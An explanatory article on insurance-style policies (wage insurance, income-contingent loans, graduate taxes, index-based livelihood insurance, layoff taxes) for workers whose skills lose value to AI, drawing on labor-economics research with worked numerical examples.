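# Wage insurance, income-contingent loans and graduate taxes for workers whose skills AI makes obsolete

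## What workers lose when a skill loses value, and how that loss can be shared

Wage insurance, income-contingent loans and graduate taxes move part of the financial risk of a career from the worker to other people, usually taxpayers. Governments and economists developed them for older problems, chiefly the cost of university and layoffs caused by foreign trade. They might also help workers whose skills lose market value because AI can now do the same work. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, listed wage insurance in its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) among the measures worth taking even while unemployment stays near 5%, in a scenario where AI is "steadily compressing the value of skills that workers spent years acquiring".

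People with savings can limit their risk by spreading their money over hundreds of companies, but workers cannot do the same with their skills. A translator with fifteen years in the trade cannot hold a small stake in nine other occupations, or sell the skill when its price begins to fall. If demand drops, the translator bears the loss unless somebody has agreed beforehand to share it.

Displaced workers lose their jobs because the work has gone, not because of their conduct. They can lose money in four ways. Their pay stops between jobs. Their next job may pay less than the old one, and the gap can last until retirement. If they retrain to close the gap, they pay fees and give up wages while studying. The retraining may also fail, because they drop out, find no job in the new field, or enter a field whose skills then lose value to AI as well.

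### How large the losses are

For people who had held their jobs for years, the lower wage is by far the largest of these losses. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2011), in *Policies to Reduce High-Tenured Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses Through Retraining*, estimate that displaced workers with at least three years in the job typically lose 15% to 25% of annual earnings for the rest of their working lives, or about $220,000 in all. As a rule of thumb, they attribute about 15% of the total to unemployment and 85% to lower earnings after the worker finds another job.

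In an earlier study, the same three economists followed displaced workers in Pennsylvania from the late 1970s. Over ten years, these workers earned 25% less than they would have in their old jobs. Manufacturing workers who moved to another sector earned about 40% less, and even those who found work in the same industry lost more than 15%. Wage records from Washington State show that losses were larger for workers with longer tenure. Four years after displacement, the average drop was 10% for people who had spent one and a half to three years in the lost job, 23% for those who had spent three to six years, and more than 30% for those who had been there longer.

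Minimum-wage workers lose little in the long run, because their next job pays about what the last one did. The evidence on workers with short tenure is less consistent. Jacobson and colleagues also cite national surveys in which workers with three years of tenure or less suffered no lasting loss, which does not quite fit the 10% drop in Washington. The $220,000 figure is for people who lost their jobs in a recession, so it probably overstates the loss from a layoff in good times.

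A competent worker can be worth much less to the next employer for several reasons. Some of what a long-serving employee knows, such as a company's practices and people, is useful only in that company, and some is useful only in one industry. The occupation itself may also have changed while the worker was in it, a possibility that matters more for AI. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss in the United States.

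The researchers used the skill requirements in nearly all online job advertisements to measure how much demand for computer and software skills grew in each occupation between 2007 and 2017. They then matched those measures to survey data on what displaced workers earned before and after losing their jobs. In their summary of the research, they report that people from the occupations with the fastest growth in software requirements lost the most earnings, and that this result comes from workers who left those occupations. For example, a drafter who loses a job may find that every advertisement for drafters now requires a design program the old employer never used, and so take lower-paid work where the old skills still count.

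That research concerns technology that required more of workers. AI may also require less of them, by doing the task outright, and the losses could then fall differently. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to distinguish labor-saving technology from labor-augmenting technology, which makes workers more productive. Exposure to labor-saving technology predicted lower earnings and more job loss for all kinds of workers. Labor-augmenting technology raised employment and total wages in the occupation, yet it still predicted losses for older and highly paid people already working there. Experienced workers can therefore lose even if a forecast that AI will "complement" their job is correct.

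Jacobson and colleagues calculate that a worker needs, on average, the equivalent of two academic years of retraining to recover from a 20% drop in earnings. The federal training vouchers of the time were worth about a tenth of what a long-tenured worker needed. Whether such training pays for itself is disputed.

### What unemployment insurance covers

Most rich countries already share one of the four losses. In the United States, unemployment insurance pays part of the old wage to people who lose a job through no fault of their own, while they look for another. It replaces about 47% of former earnings on average, according to Jacobson and colleagues. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina stop at 12 and Massachusetts goes to 30.

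Unemployment insurance payments end when the worker takes a job, but most of the loss comes afterward. If 15% of the loss falls during unemployment and 85% after it, a program that replaced 47% of earnings until the worker found a job would cover about 7% of the total loss. The true share is likely to be lower. Benefits often run out before people find work, and in 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that almost three quarters of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied. States generally require about a year of earnings before a claim, which excludes many new graduates, and self-employed and gig workers usually aren't covered. Unemployment insurance also does not pay for retraining, though it can give workers time to start.

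Unemployment insurance may help less directly. Ko (2024), in *Does Unemployment Insurance Attenuate the Scarring Effect?*, compared American states as their rules changed and found that 13 more weeks of benefits cut displaced workers' earnings losses over ten years by 10% to 15%. The gain came almost entirely from working more hours, and wage rates barely changed. Longer benefits seem to help people get back into steadier employment without restoring the pay their old skills earned.

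### AI's effects on jobs and pay by late 2026

The visible effects so far are mostly limited to young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, up to June 2026, and found no widespread displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Most of the gap arose because employers hired fewer young people, while layoffs and base pay changed little.

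Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not present this as proof that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks once they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. Both results can be right, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes a shop job instead does not count as unemployed. Banque de France's *Generative AI* describes a similar pattern in France, where permanent hiring of young people fell more in exposed occupations, but total employment at firms that use AI heavily was no different from that at other firms. The American evidence is also harder to interpret because hiring is depressed across the whole labor market, as the economist Elise Gould noted in EPI's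 *Hiring rebounded in August, but long-term unemployment continued to rise* (2026).

Evidence on people who have lost jobs is thinner. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei's study of workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025. These workers took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for those aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger workers. Mei found effects of similar size in four decades of earlier technological layoffs. In those layoffs, young, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in earnings over ten years as other workers did.

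Displaced workers' pay in their new jobs has worsened overall. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts 3.3 million people who lost jobs between 2023 and 2025 that they had held for at least three years, 746,000 more than in the previous survey. Lichtenberg reports that about 49% of those who went from one full-time job to another earned as much as before or more, down from about 62% in the previous survey. These figures cover all causes of displacement, and nobody has yet shown how much of the change is due to AI.

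Employers' explanations for job cuts are a poor guide to AI's effect. A company that is shrinking for ordinary reasons may prefer to attribute its cuts to new technology. Employers cited AI for 120,136 announced job cuts in the first nine months of 2026, about a fifth of all cuts. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) puts the October figure at only around 1,200.

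Exposure to AI also does not always lead to hardship. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* counts 37.1 million Americans in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million of them in occupations whose members are relatively well equipped to change jobs. Another 6.1 million, 4.2% of the workforce, are in exposed occupations and poorly equipped to change jobs.

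The finding about hiring complicates the design of insurance. A 23-year-old who can't get hired has lost something, but has no previous wage to measure the loss against and usually can't claim unemployment benefits.

### Pooling a risk, and what gets in the way

Insurance works by pooling risk. Many people each pay a small, certain amount so that the few who suffer a large loss do not bear it alone. Suppose 1,000 households each have a one-in-1,000 chance of losing a $300,000 house to fire this year. If each pays $300, the pool collects $300,000, which is enough to cover the losses in an average year.

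Moral hazard is the change in behavior that follows from being insured. For example, a driver with full cover on a rental car might squeeze into a tighter parking space. Similarly, a displaced worker who receives an income top-up may, without any dishonesty, search less hard for a job or settle for a lower wage.

Adverse selection occurs when the people who expect to claim the most are the most likely to buy insurance, as when dental insurance appeals most to people who already have a toothache. An accountant who has watched their firm test software on their work knows something about their risk of losing income that an insurer does not. If the insurer raises its price to cover such customers, safer ones leave, which may force further increases until the market collapses.

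Aggregate risk is the risk of a loss that strikes many people at once, so insurers cannot average it away by pooling those people. If an earthquake damages every house in a city, an insurer with customers only in that city cannot use premiums from undamaged houses to pay the claims. AI could also cause many workers to suffer losses at the same time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports a finding by Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, when jobs are already scarce. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that when demand for a skill fades gradually, some of its holders retire and newcomers choose other fields, so fewer people lose their jobs than in a sudden drop.

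Four instruments are meant to share these risks. Wage insurance is a temporary payment covering part of the gap between a displaced worker's old wage and a lower new one. An income-contingent loan pays for training, and the borrower repays a share of income above a threshold until the debt is cleared or, after a set time, the lender forgives the balance. An income share agreement is a voluntary contract in which a school or investor pays for training in return for a fixed share of the student's earnings for a set period. A graduate tax is a compulsory extra tax on the earnings of people whose education or training the state paid for. Unlike wage insurance, the other three instruments deal with the cost of retraining and the chance that it fails, because a person who earns little afterwards pays little back.

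### A worker with a choice to make

In this example, a 45-year-old who earns $80,000 a year loses the job to AI with 20 working years left. One employer offers $60,000 a year, starting now. The worker could instead retrain at a cost of $20,000, after which annual pay could be $90,000, $60,000 or $40,000. The totals below leave out taxes, interest, inflation and any pay given up during the course.

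| Path | Yearly pay | 20-year total, less training cost | Compared with the $60,000 job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old job, had it lasted | $80,000 | $1,600,000 | +$400,000 |
| Lower-paid job now | $60,000 | $1,200,000 | 0 |
| Retrain, high pay | $90,000 | $1,780,000 | +$580,000 |
| Retrain, middling pay | $60,000 | $1,180,000 | −$20,000 |
| Retrain, low pay | $40,000 | $780,000 | −$420,000 |

The immediate pay cut is 25%, at the top of the range that Jacobson and colleagues give. If the three results of retraining are equally likely, the course is worth an average of about $47,000 more than the job on offer. Yet two of the three leave the worker worse off than taking the job, one of them by $420,000, and a full year without pay during the course would turn the average gain into a loss. Someone with a mortgage and few savings could reasonably refuse that risk despite the average gain. Researchers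 at Brookings, citing earlier work by the economist Raj Chetty, note that displaced workers with savings search longer and find better matches, while those without savings end up in worse jobs.

A fund that paid for a thousand such workers could plan mainly around the average outcome if their outcomes were independent. If all thousand had trained for the same occupation and AI then devalued their skills, most of them would end up at $40,000 at the same time, and pooling them would have reduced the fund's risk very little.

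## Why private insurers do not sell cover against career loss

Private insurers sell little cover against losing a job and almost none against a lasting fall in pay. Ordinary income protection insurance pays when illness or injury stops somebody working. It does not cover redundancy, according to *Income protection insurance*, a guide from Ireland's consumer authority, the CCPC. In India, insurers offer job-loss cover as an add-on, according to the Hindi-language news outlet Patrika (2026).

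At least two startups have announced insurance against losing a job to AI. Journal of Cyber Policy's *AI job loss insurance unveiled by YC-backed Singularity* (2025) reports that Singularity launched one policy, SingularityShield, in May 2025. According to Artemis' *Artificial intelligence taken your job?*, it would pay up to half of net pay for three, six or twelve months if the worker loses the job involuntarily and Singularity's own index of AI displacement has passed an agreed threshold. Singularity was still planning to find insurers to carry the risk. BetaList's *eve* describes a similar subscription for software engineers, with indicative prices "ahead of launch". As of December 2026, neither product appears to be on sale with a named insurer behind it. Even if SingularityShield were available with an insurer's backing, its payments would end within a year, and most of a displaced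 worker's loss comes later, from lower pay in the next job.

Private insurers do not sell cover against career loss, even though many people facing uncorrelated income risks would seem ideal for an insurance pool (Money and Banking, *financial innovation and risk management*, 2014). Economists usually explain the missing market by adverse selection, aggregate risk or the difficulty of pledging future earnings.

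### Adverse selection

Suppose an insurer offers to pay $10,000 to any customer who loses their job this year. Its customers fall into five groups of equal size, with different chances of losing their jobs. Workers know which group they belong to, but the insurer does not, so it must charge everyone the same price. Each worker will pay up to 1.3 times their own expected payout.

| Chance of loss | Expected payout | Most they will pay | Premium $1,200 | Premium $2,300 | Premium $3,000 |
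|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200 | $260 | leave | – | – |
| 4% | $400 | $520 | leave | – | – |
| 8% | $800 | $1,040 | leave | – | – |
| 16% | $1,600 | $2,080 | stay | leave | – |
| 30% | $3,000 | $3,900 | stay | stay | stay |

If everybody bought the policy, the insurer would break even at $1,200, ignoring its running costs. At that price only the 16% and 30% groups buy, and their claims average $2,300. When the insurer raises the premium to $2,300, the 16% group leaves too. The premium settles at $3,000, and only the riskiest fifth of workers buy the policy. The other four groups go without insurance, although all of them would have paid 30% more than their own expected claims. If workers had been willing to pay 1.44 times their expected claims, the 16% group would have stayed at $2,300.

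Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, tested whether workers know enough about their own risk to cause this kind of unraveling. The main data came from a long-running American survey of people over 50 and their spouses. Interviewers asked respondents with jobs to estimate their percentage chance of losing their job in the next 12 months. Hendren compared 26,640 answers with what happened afterward.

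About 3.1% lost their jobs involuntarily within the year. On average, workers had put the risk at 15.7%, which was too high, but their estimates still helped predict who would lose a job. Those whose estimate was 10 percentage points higher were about 0.8 percentage points more likely to lose their jobs, even among people with similar industries, occupations, pay, tenure and ages. Workers also acted on what they knew. In a second survey, households cut their food spending by 2.7% in the year before the main earner became unemployed, although their income had not yet fallen.

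Hendren then compared two mark-ups over the fair price, the premium that just covers expected claims. One is the mark-up workers would pay, which Hendren inferred from how much households cut spending, and how often spouses took jobs, when a worker lost a job or was at risk of losing one. The main estimates of this mark-up range from about 16% to 60%.

The other is the mark-up an insurer would need to cover the worse risks who also buy. For a worker with risk p, Hendren calculates a "pooled price ratio":

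T(p) = [E / (1 − E)] × [(1 − p) / p]

Here E is the average risk among everyone whose risk is p or higher, and the mark-up is T minus 1. For the 16% group in the example, E is 23% and T is 1.57, a mark-up of 57%. That is higher than the 44% in the simpler arithmetic because workers in Hendren's model pay for the policy only if they keep their jobs.

Among the surveyed workers, the mark-up insurers would need averaged at least 77%. A second estimate, which requires stronger assumptions about the errors in people's answers, is 336% even at the risk level where insurance would be easiest to sell. Hendren concludes that insurers could not profit at any price. This conclusion depends heavily on the 336% estimate, because under some assumptions workers would pay a mark-up of around 90%, which is above the 77% minimum.

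The usual precautions would not help an insurer much. A six-month waiting period lowered the minimum markup only from 77% to 58%. Selling only to people with at least five years in the job raised it to 110%, because a few hidden bad risks add a lot to the cost of an otherwise safe pool. Those long-serving workers are also the ones who lose most when displaced. Companies that tried the market had similar trouble. PayCheck Guardian began selling policies in 2008 and stopped in 2009, and industry consultants blamed the fact that customers knew more about their own situation than the insurer did. Hendren roughly estimates that a later product, IncomeAssure, charged more than 500% over the fair price.

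Moral hazard alone probably does not explain the missing market. Hendren argues that insurers could still sell very small policies at a profit if private information did not prevent it, because such policies hardly change how people behave.

Exaggerated fear could in principle make the market viable, since frightened workers would pay more. Hendren calculates that workers would have to think job loss 5.7 times as likely as it is, but he divides a full price, 4.3 times the fair premium, by a mark-up of 0.75. Dividing it by the corresponding full price, 1.75, gives about 2.5. Fear of AI might reach that level for some people. *Young workers desire protection against job loss to AI*, by Briah, describes a British survey from June 2025 in which 63% of workers aged 18 to 34 said they would buy AI job-loss cover if it existed, against 23% of those aged 55 and over. However, the respondents were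 not committing to pay for it, and a market that depended on exaggerated fear would overcharge most of its customers.

### Whether workers know their exposure to AI

There seems to be no direct study of whether workers know their own exposure to AI better than an insurer could. They probably do for the coming year, since they can see which of their tasks their employer is giving to AI. An insurer can learn more about whole occupations, and public data may help. In 2026, California launched an "early warning system" for AI job loss (Constantz, 2026, *California Government Launches AI Job Loss Tracker as Layoff Fears Grow*).

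Workers' advantage over insurers in knowing their own risk is likely to shrink for job losses further in the future. In Hendren's data, people who lost their jobs within a year had estimated their risk 19.7 percentage points higher than people who kept theirs. When the loss was one to two years away, the difference was 9.4 points. An insurer might therefore attract a less risky mix of customers by selling long policies early, before workers know much about their own risk. But it would then have to cover any job losses AI caused over those years.

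### Aggregate risk

Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 workers, each with an independent 3% chance of losing their job this year. It can expect 3,000 claims, and in about 19 years out of 20 the number will be within roughly 110 of that. Suppose instead that the chance is 2% for everyone in half of all years and 4% in the other half. The average is still 3,000, but the insurer gets about 2,000 claims in good years and 4,000 in bad ones. Covering a million workers would not make that swing any smaller as a proportion of total claims.

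If each policy's loss has variance σ² and any two losses have correlation ρ, the average loss across n policies has variance σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]. Selling more policies shrinks (1 − ρ)/n toward zero but does not change ρ.

Hendren doubts that aggregate risk explains the missing market, because the calendar year accounted for only 0.19% of the variation in who lost a job. An insurer could tie its payments to the national unemployment rate and cover the remaining 99.81%. But the 0.19% figure understates how much an insurer's total claims would vary from year to year. In the example above, the year explains only about 0.3% of the variation between individuals, yet claims are twice as high in bad years as in good ones. By the same arithmetic, 0.19% implies that yearly claims would typically be about a quarter above or below their average. Insurers can hold reserves against swings of that size,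 so Hendren's conclusion is still reasonable for the period in the data.

AI could cause a much larger swing. If the yearly rate of job loss rose from 3% to 15%, an insurer that had priced for 3% would owe five times what it had planned. It could hold enough capital for that, but customers would have to pay for the capital even in years without a surge, and the insurer has no past record from which to estimate the odds of one. Covering many occupations would help only if AI affected them at different times. Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, therefore favors insurance if AI causes short spells of unemployment, and an income guarantee if joblessness becomes widespread and lasting.

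### The difficulty of pledging future earnings

Most people's wealth consists mainly of their future pay. In *Institutions for managing risks to living standards*, the economist Robert Shiller estimated that the value of future labor income made up 73.7% of American national wealth in 1996, and financial assets 16.2%. A lender can repossess a house but cannot take over a career, and someone who owes a share of future earnings can reduce what they pay by working less or moving abroad.

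People cannot fully insure one another against career loss if those who end up earning more can back out. A translator and an electrician, both aged 22, might agree that whoever earns more at 45 will compensate the other. If AI then cuts translators' pay, the electrician has a strong reason to break the agreement. Parsons (2019), in *The Simple Analytics of Job Displacement Insurance*, observes that full wage insurance would have to pool the earnings of winners and losers in this way, and that nobody has seriously proposed it. Most designs instead collect a premium from everyone and pay losers part of what they lost.

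Workers who pay premiums in advance don't need to make the pledge, so this difficulty cannot explain why insurers don't sell small one-year policies. It matters more for cover large enough to protect a career. The long-tenured workers in Hendren's data had about a 1.75% chance of losing their jobs each year. If each job loss cost $220,000 over a lifetime, the figure Jacobson and colleagues give, the fair premium would be about $3,850 a year before any mark-up. Many workers would rather pay later, in years when their careers had gone well. Income share agreements try to collect such payments by contract, and graduate taxes collect them by law.

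### Livelihood insurance

Shiller proposed a way to avoid the problem of private information. Under his "livelihood insurance", described in a 2003 book and a column in the Taipei Times (2006), a private insurer would pay policyholders a stream of income if average income in their occupation and region fell. Because the payment would not depend on a person's own job or pay, workers could not raise it by searching less hard for work, and knowing that their manager disliked them would not help them choose when to buy. Insurers would first need reliable income indexes for each field, as Knowledge at Wharton noted in a review of the book.

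The weakness of index insurance is that the payout can differ from a person's own loss, which insurers call basis risk. Imagine 100 translators who each earn $60,000. AI cuts the pay of 20 of them to $30,000 and doesn't affect the other 80. Average income falls by 10%, so a policy that covered the fall in the average would pay each translator $6,000. The total payout of $600,000 equals the total loss, but the 20 who lost $30,000 recover only a fifth of it, and the other 80 receive $6,000 although they lost nothing.

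The result could be worse if the index counted only people still working as translators. If the 20 left for other work, the average income of those who remained would still be $60,000 and the policy would pay nothing. This is a serious problem for insurance against AI, because so far employers in exposed occupations have mostly hired fewer young people while pay has changed little. An index that also followed people who left the occupation would be better but harder to compile.

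Livelihood insurance also does little about aggregate risk, since everyone in an occupation claims at the same time. Workers might still foresee a decline in their whole occupation before insurers had adjusted the price.

*Toward Livelihood Insurance*, a law article, argues that even a rough index would have directed money to restaurant workers and others in hard-hit fields during the pandemic. Without a market based on such an index, the US government could not measure losses accurately and sent payments to taxpayers generally. The article considers how governments could help create such a market.

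### Assets that pay if machines take most jobs

The economist Robin Hanson, on his blog Overcoming Bias, proposes a way to deal with aggregate risk. It starts with a precise definition of the disaster, such as labor force participation falling from above 35% to below 10% in less than ten years, before a set date. A seller then splits units of a global investment fund into two claims each. One claim becomes a full unit if the disaster happens, and the other does if it does not. Workers buy the disaster claims and investors buy the rest.

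Suppose a unit costs $100 and the disaster claim sells for $5. The other claim should then sell for $95, since the two together equal one unit. A worker who spends $1,000 gets 200 disaster claims. If the disaster happens, they turn into 200 fund units, worth $20,000 at today's prices. If not, they expire worthless and the investors make a profit. No insurer can go bankrupt, because the assets are already set aside. Workers have no special knowledge of the event and cannot bring it about by working less.

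Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk of loss would cost about $300 a year. That premium would cover one year's pay. Covering 20 years' pay at the same odds would cost about $6,000 a year, ignoring investment returns.

The larger gap is that the claims pay nothing in less extreme cases. If AI put a fifth of workers out of their jobs and participation stayed above the threshold, none of them would receive a payout. Hanson notes that people who lost their jobs early could sell their claims at a higher price if the disaster had begun to look likely. But a translator displaced while most other jobs looked safe would get very little from selling.

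Another objection, from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, is that mass unemployment could damage society in ways that would hurt insured people too. Hanson replied that the damage would be smaller if more people had insurance. A reader asked why anyone would honor the claims if the owners of the machines controlled the government, and another commenter answered that owners of capital usually want property rights enforced. Hanson thinks current regulations may prevent sales to workers. He says he has approached people who worry about AI, but none of them has pursued the plan.

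### Insurance from employers

Employers already supply some income insurance by paying fixed wages. An employee on an hourly wage earns the same in a slow hour as in a busy one, unlike a freelancer paid by the piece. *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (Herbst, 2026) measures how moral hazard and adverse selection affect this insurance.

Herbst recruited 3,030 online workers to type sentences for five minutes. A control group earned three cents per correct sentence. Everyone else could choose between that piece rate and a fixed payment, which Herbst set at random between the equivalent of $1.20 and $21 an hour. Some workers who accepted low fixed offers got a surprise raise to $21 an hour before they started. Herbst could therefore compare people who all earned $21 an hour but had accepted very different offers.

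Both problems appeared. Fixed pay reduced the value of a worker's output by about 9%, and the least productive workers were the most willing to take low fixed pay. Among those earning $21, people who had accepted offers of $3 or less produced $4.62 worth of typing an hour, compared with $6.56 for people who had accepted only offers of $10.80 or more. Differences in background and experience did not explain the pattern, so an employer could not easily have screened out the less productive workers.

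The market shrank but did not collapse. Herbst estimates that 55% of the workers would give up some expected pay for a fixed wage, and that 49% would get one in a competitive market. One likely reason the market did not collapse is that employers on the platform can reject poor work, which also harms the worker's rating. But a five-minute typing job differs greatly from a career, and a fixed wage protects a worker only while the job lasts.

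Severance pay extends the employer's protection past that point. Parsons treats it as a form of wage insurance that pays a fixed sum, whatever the worker earns next. The payment therefore gives workers no reason to accept a lower wage. Workers' losses grow with tenure, so a payment that rises with years of service can roughly match them.

Hendren suggests that employers may know as much as their workers do about coming job losses, which should make them better insurers than an outside company. They may still limit severance because generous payments could weaken effort or attract people who expect to need them. A firm's layoffs also tend to happen at the same time, so an employer losing its customers to AI would owe severance to many people when it is least able to pay.

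## Whether workers, employers, AI companies or taxpayers should bear the risk

Workers whose skills lose value to AI bear most of the loss by default because private insurers sell little cover against it. To change that, a government would have to charge the employer that cuts the job, the company that sells the AI, or taxpayers.

### Workers

One argument for leaving the loss with workers is that they choose their own occupations and keep the higher pay when the choice turns out well, so they should accept the loss when it turns out badly. But this is only fair if they could have known roughly what they were risking.

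Someone who began training as a programmer or translator in 2015 could have known that machines sometimes replace workers. *The Case for Wage Insurance* (LaLonde 2007) recounts that Congress passed a law as early as 1962 to retrain people who had lost jobs to automation. But to avoid the loss, they needed to know which occupations AI would affect and roughly when. ChatGPT was seven years away, and employers in many fields were asking for more software skills. The workers in Hendren's survey were already much worse at foreseeing a job loss one to two years away, and a student in 2015 would have needed to see about ten years ahead.

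Even economists can't yet make that forecast. Dynan and colleagues (2026) declined to attach probabilities to their four scenarios for AI's economic effects because doing so seemed "exceedingly difficult". They also quote Strauss (2025), who wrote that the people automation leaves behind "often did everything society asked of them".

Most people who trained in 2015 have not yet suffered visible losses from AI. Employers have mainly cut back on hiring 22- to 25-year-olds, who had little more warning than people who trained in 2015. A 22-year-old in 2026 who started a degree at 18 enrolled a few months before ChatGPT was released.

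The argument that workers should bear the risk because they chose their field is stronger for people choosing now. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites a model in which the best tax on robots falls to zero as displaced workers retire and newcomers choose jobs with full knowledge of automation. But even an informed choice is no reason to deny workers insurance, since homeowners choose their houses and still insure them against fire. LaLonde estimates that long-tenured workers have a 0.3% to 0.5% chance each year of losing their job and then earning at least 20% less for a long time, which he thinks is more likely than a house fire.

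The other main argument is that protection slows adjustment, so even blameless workers might have to bear the loss if compensating them keeps them out of new work. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Gramm and Solon (2026) attribute part of American prosperity to how quickly workers move from shrinking businesses to growing ones, and argue that public programs have slowed this movement. Their main example is Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the US program of 1962 to 2022 for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. Participants returned to work more slowly than others who lost jobs at the same time, and their earnings did not improve. They also cite a 1988 study by Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer, who found that each extra week of unemployment benefits kept people out of work for up to a day longer.

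Extending unemployment benefits modestly lengthens unemployment. By that estimate, 13 extra weeks of benefits would add at most 13 days of unemployment, and Ko found that an extension of that length also reduced workers' long-run earnings losses. The comparison for TAA is weaker evidence because the program paid extended benefits to people in training, which delays a return to work by design, and people who found good jobs quickly had less reason to sign up. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026) cites recent studies finding that TAA helped its participants more than earlier researchers had thought, although it reached only a minority of the workers it was meant for.

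Gramm and Solon's evidence on benefits also concerns payments that stop when a worker finds a job. Wage insurance payments start then, so they reward a quick return to work.

Gramm and Solon propose a national AI system combined with a work requirement, instead of more income support. The system would assess unemployed people, train them and match them with openings. Better matching would probably help, but LaLonde reports that earlier job-search services rarely shortened unemployment by more than two weeks, and they could do little about lower pay in the next job.

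### Employers

Employers decide whom to lay off, but other people bear part of the cost. Suppose a firm would save $6,000 by replacing a worker with AI, and the worker would then draw $10,000 in unemployment benefits. The firm would gain from the layoff, but the firm and the benefit fund together would lose $4,000. If the firm had to repay the $10,000, it would keep the worker.

In *The Optimal Design of Unemployment Insurance and Employment Protection. A First Pass*, Blanchard and Tirole show that in a simple economy where workers dislike risk and firms do not, the best policy combines unemployment insurance with a layoff tax equal to the benefits paid. A government could set the tax as a fixed sum, or wait to see how long the worker stays unemployed and charge for that period. *Employment Protection Reform*, a lecture on such taxes, favors the second method because the charge then reflects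 the actual cost.

American states have used a version of the second method, called experience rating, since the 1930s. When a firm's former employees claim unemployment benefits, the state raises the firm's unemployment insurance tax rate in later years. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) points out that states often cap the increase, so firms with many layoffs may not pay the full cost.

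Experience rating prevents some layoffs. *Experience Rating as an Automatic Stabilizer* (Duggan, Johnston and Guo, 2022) compared states with different penalties and found that the average penalty made firms' adjustment to a fall in demand 11% smaller. According to NBER's *The Structure of UI Taxes Affects Firms’ Layoff Decisions* (2023), experience rating may have prevented nearly a million layoffs in the 2007–2009 recession.

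But it also discourages hiring. *Unemployment Insurance Taxes and Labor Demand* (Johnston, 2021) found that Florida firms whose tax rates rose hired substantially less, while layoffs and wages did not change. Johnston attributes 12% of the unemployment that followed the Great Recession to these tax increases. *Payroll Tax Incidence* (2023) reports a similar fall in hiring, largest for young and low-paid workers. The findings are compatible because firms avoid layoffs to keep their future taxes down, and those whose taxes rise anyway hire fewer people.

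This makes experience rating a poor match for the changes so far, which have come mostly from firms hiring fewer young people. A firm pays no penalty for leaving junior posts empty, but may pay one if it hires a junior and later lays them off. In *Creating a more dynamic unemployment insurance system*, Darling argues for abolishing experience rating partly because firms regard entry-level workers as riskier hires. He adds that it gives firms a reason to use contractors instead of employees and to discourage people from claiming benefits.

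Employers may also have less control over layoffs than this argument assumes. A translation agency that installs AI has chosen to cut jobs, but another may cut jobs because its clients have started using AI themselves. If the second agency could not afford a layoff tax, other employers would have to cover the shortfall through payroll taxes.

Compulsory severance pay would make the employer pay the worker directly. According to LaLonde, only a small percentage of long-tenured displaced workers receive severance. US law requires employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, which he values at no more than two months of severance.

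### The model in "The AI Layoff Trap"

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas offer a different reason to charge employers. Workers are also customers, so layoffs at one firm reduce sales at others. In a market with N equal firms, a firm that automates keeps all the savings but bears only 1/N of the lost sales.

Suppose there are seven firms, and each pays workers $100 to do a task that AI could do for $30. When a firm automates the task, the displaced workers recover only 30% of their lost income, through new jobs or benefits, so they are $70 poorer. They spend half their income on these firms' products, so total sales fall by $35, or $5 for each firm. The firm that automated saves $70 and loses $5 in sales, while its six rivals lose the other $30.

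The model also assumes that each additional task is harder to automate. If the cost of fitting AI to the next task rises by $1 for every 1% of tasks already automated, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, because up to that point automating the next task brings in more than it costs. The firms' combined profits would be highest if all seven stopped at 35%. Both percentages come from the paper's own illustration.

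In general, the sales lost per automated task are ℓ = λ(1 − η)w, where w is the wage, λ is the share of income that workers spend on the firms' products, and η is the share of lost income that displaced workers recover. If there are N firms and k measures how quickly automation gets harder, firms automate too much by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated task, $30 in the example, would make each firm pay for the sales its rivals lose.

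Voluntary restraint would not work in this model. A firm that held back alone would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, and it would give up its own savings from automation. A tax on profits would not change firms' decisions either, because the level of automation that maximizes profit before the tax also maximizes it after.

The result depends most on η, the share of lost income that workers recover. The table keeps everything else in the example the same.

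| Lost income recovered (η) | Tasks each firm automates | Best level for the firms together | Tax per automated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 20% | $43 |
| 30% | 65% | 35% | $30 |
| 80% | 69% | 60% | $9 |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | $0 |
| 120% | 71% | 80% | $9 subsidy |

If displaced workers recover all their lost income, firms automate the right amount. If the workers move to better-paid work, firms automate too little. Wage insurance and severance pay directly raise η, the share of lost income that workers recover, so in this model they reduce excess automation as well as helping the worker.

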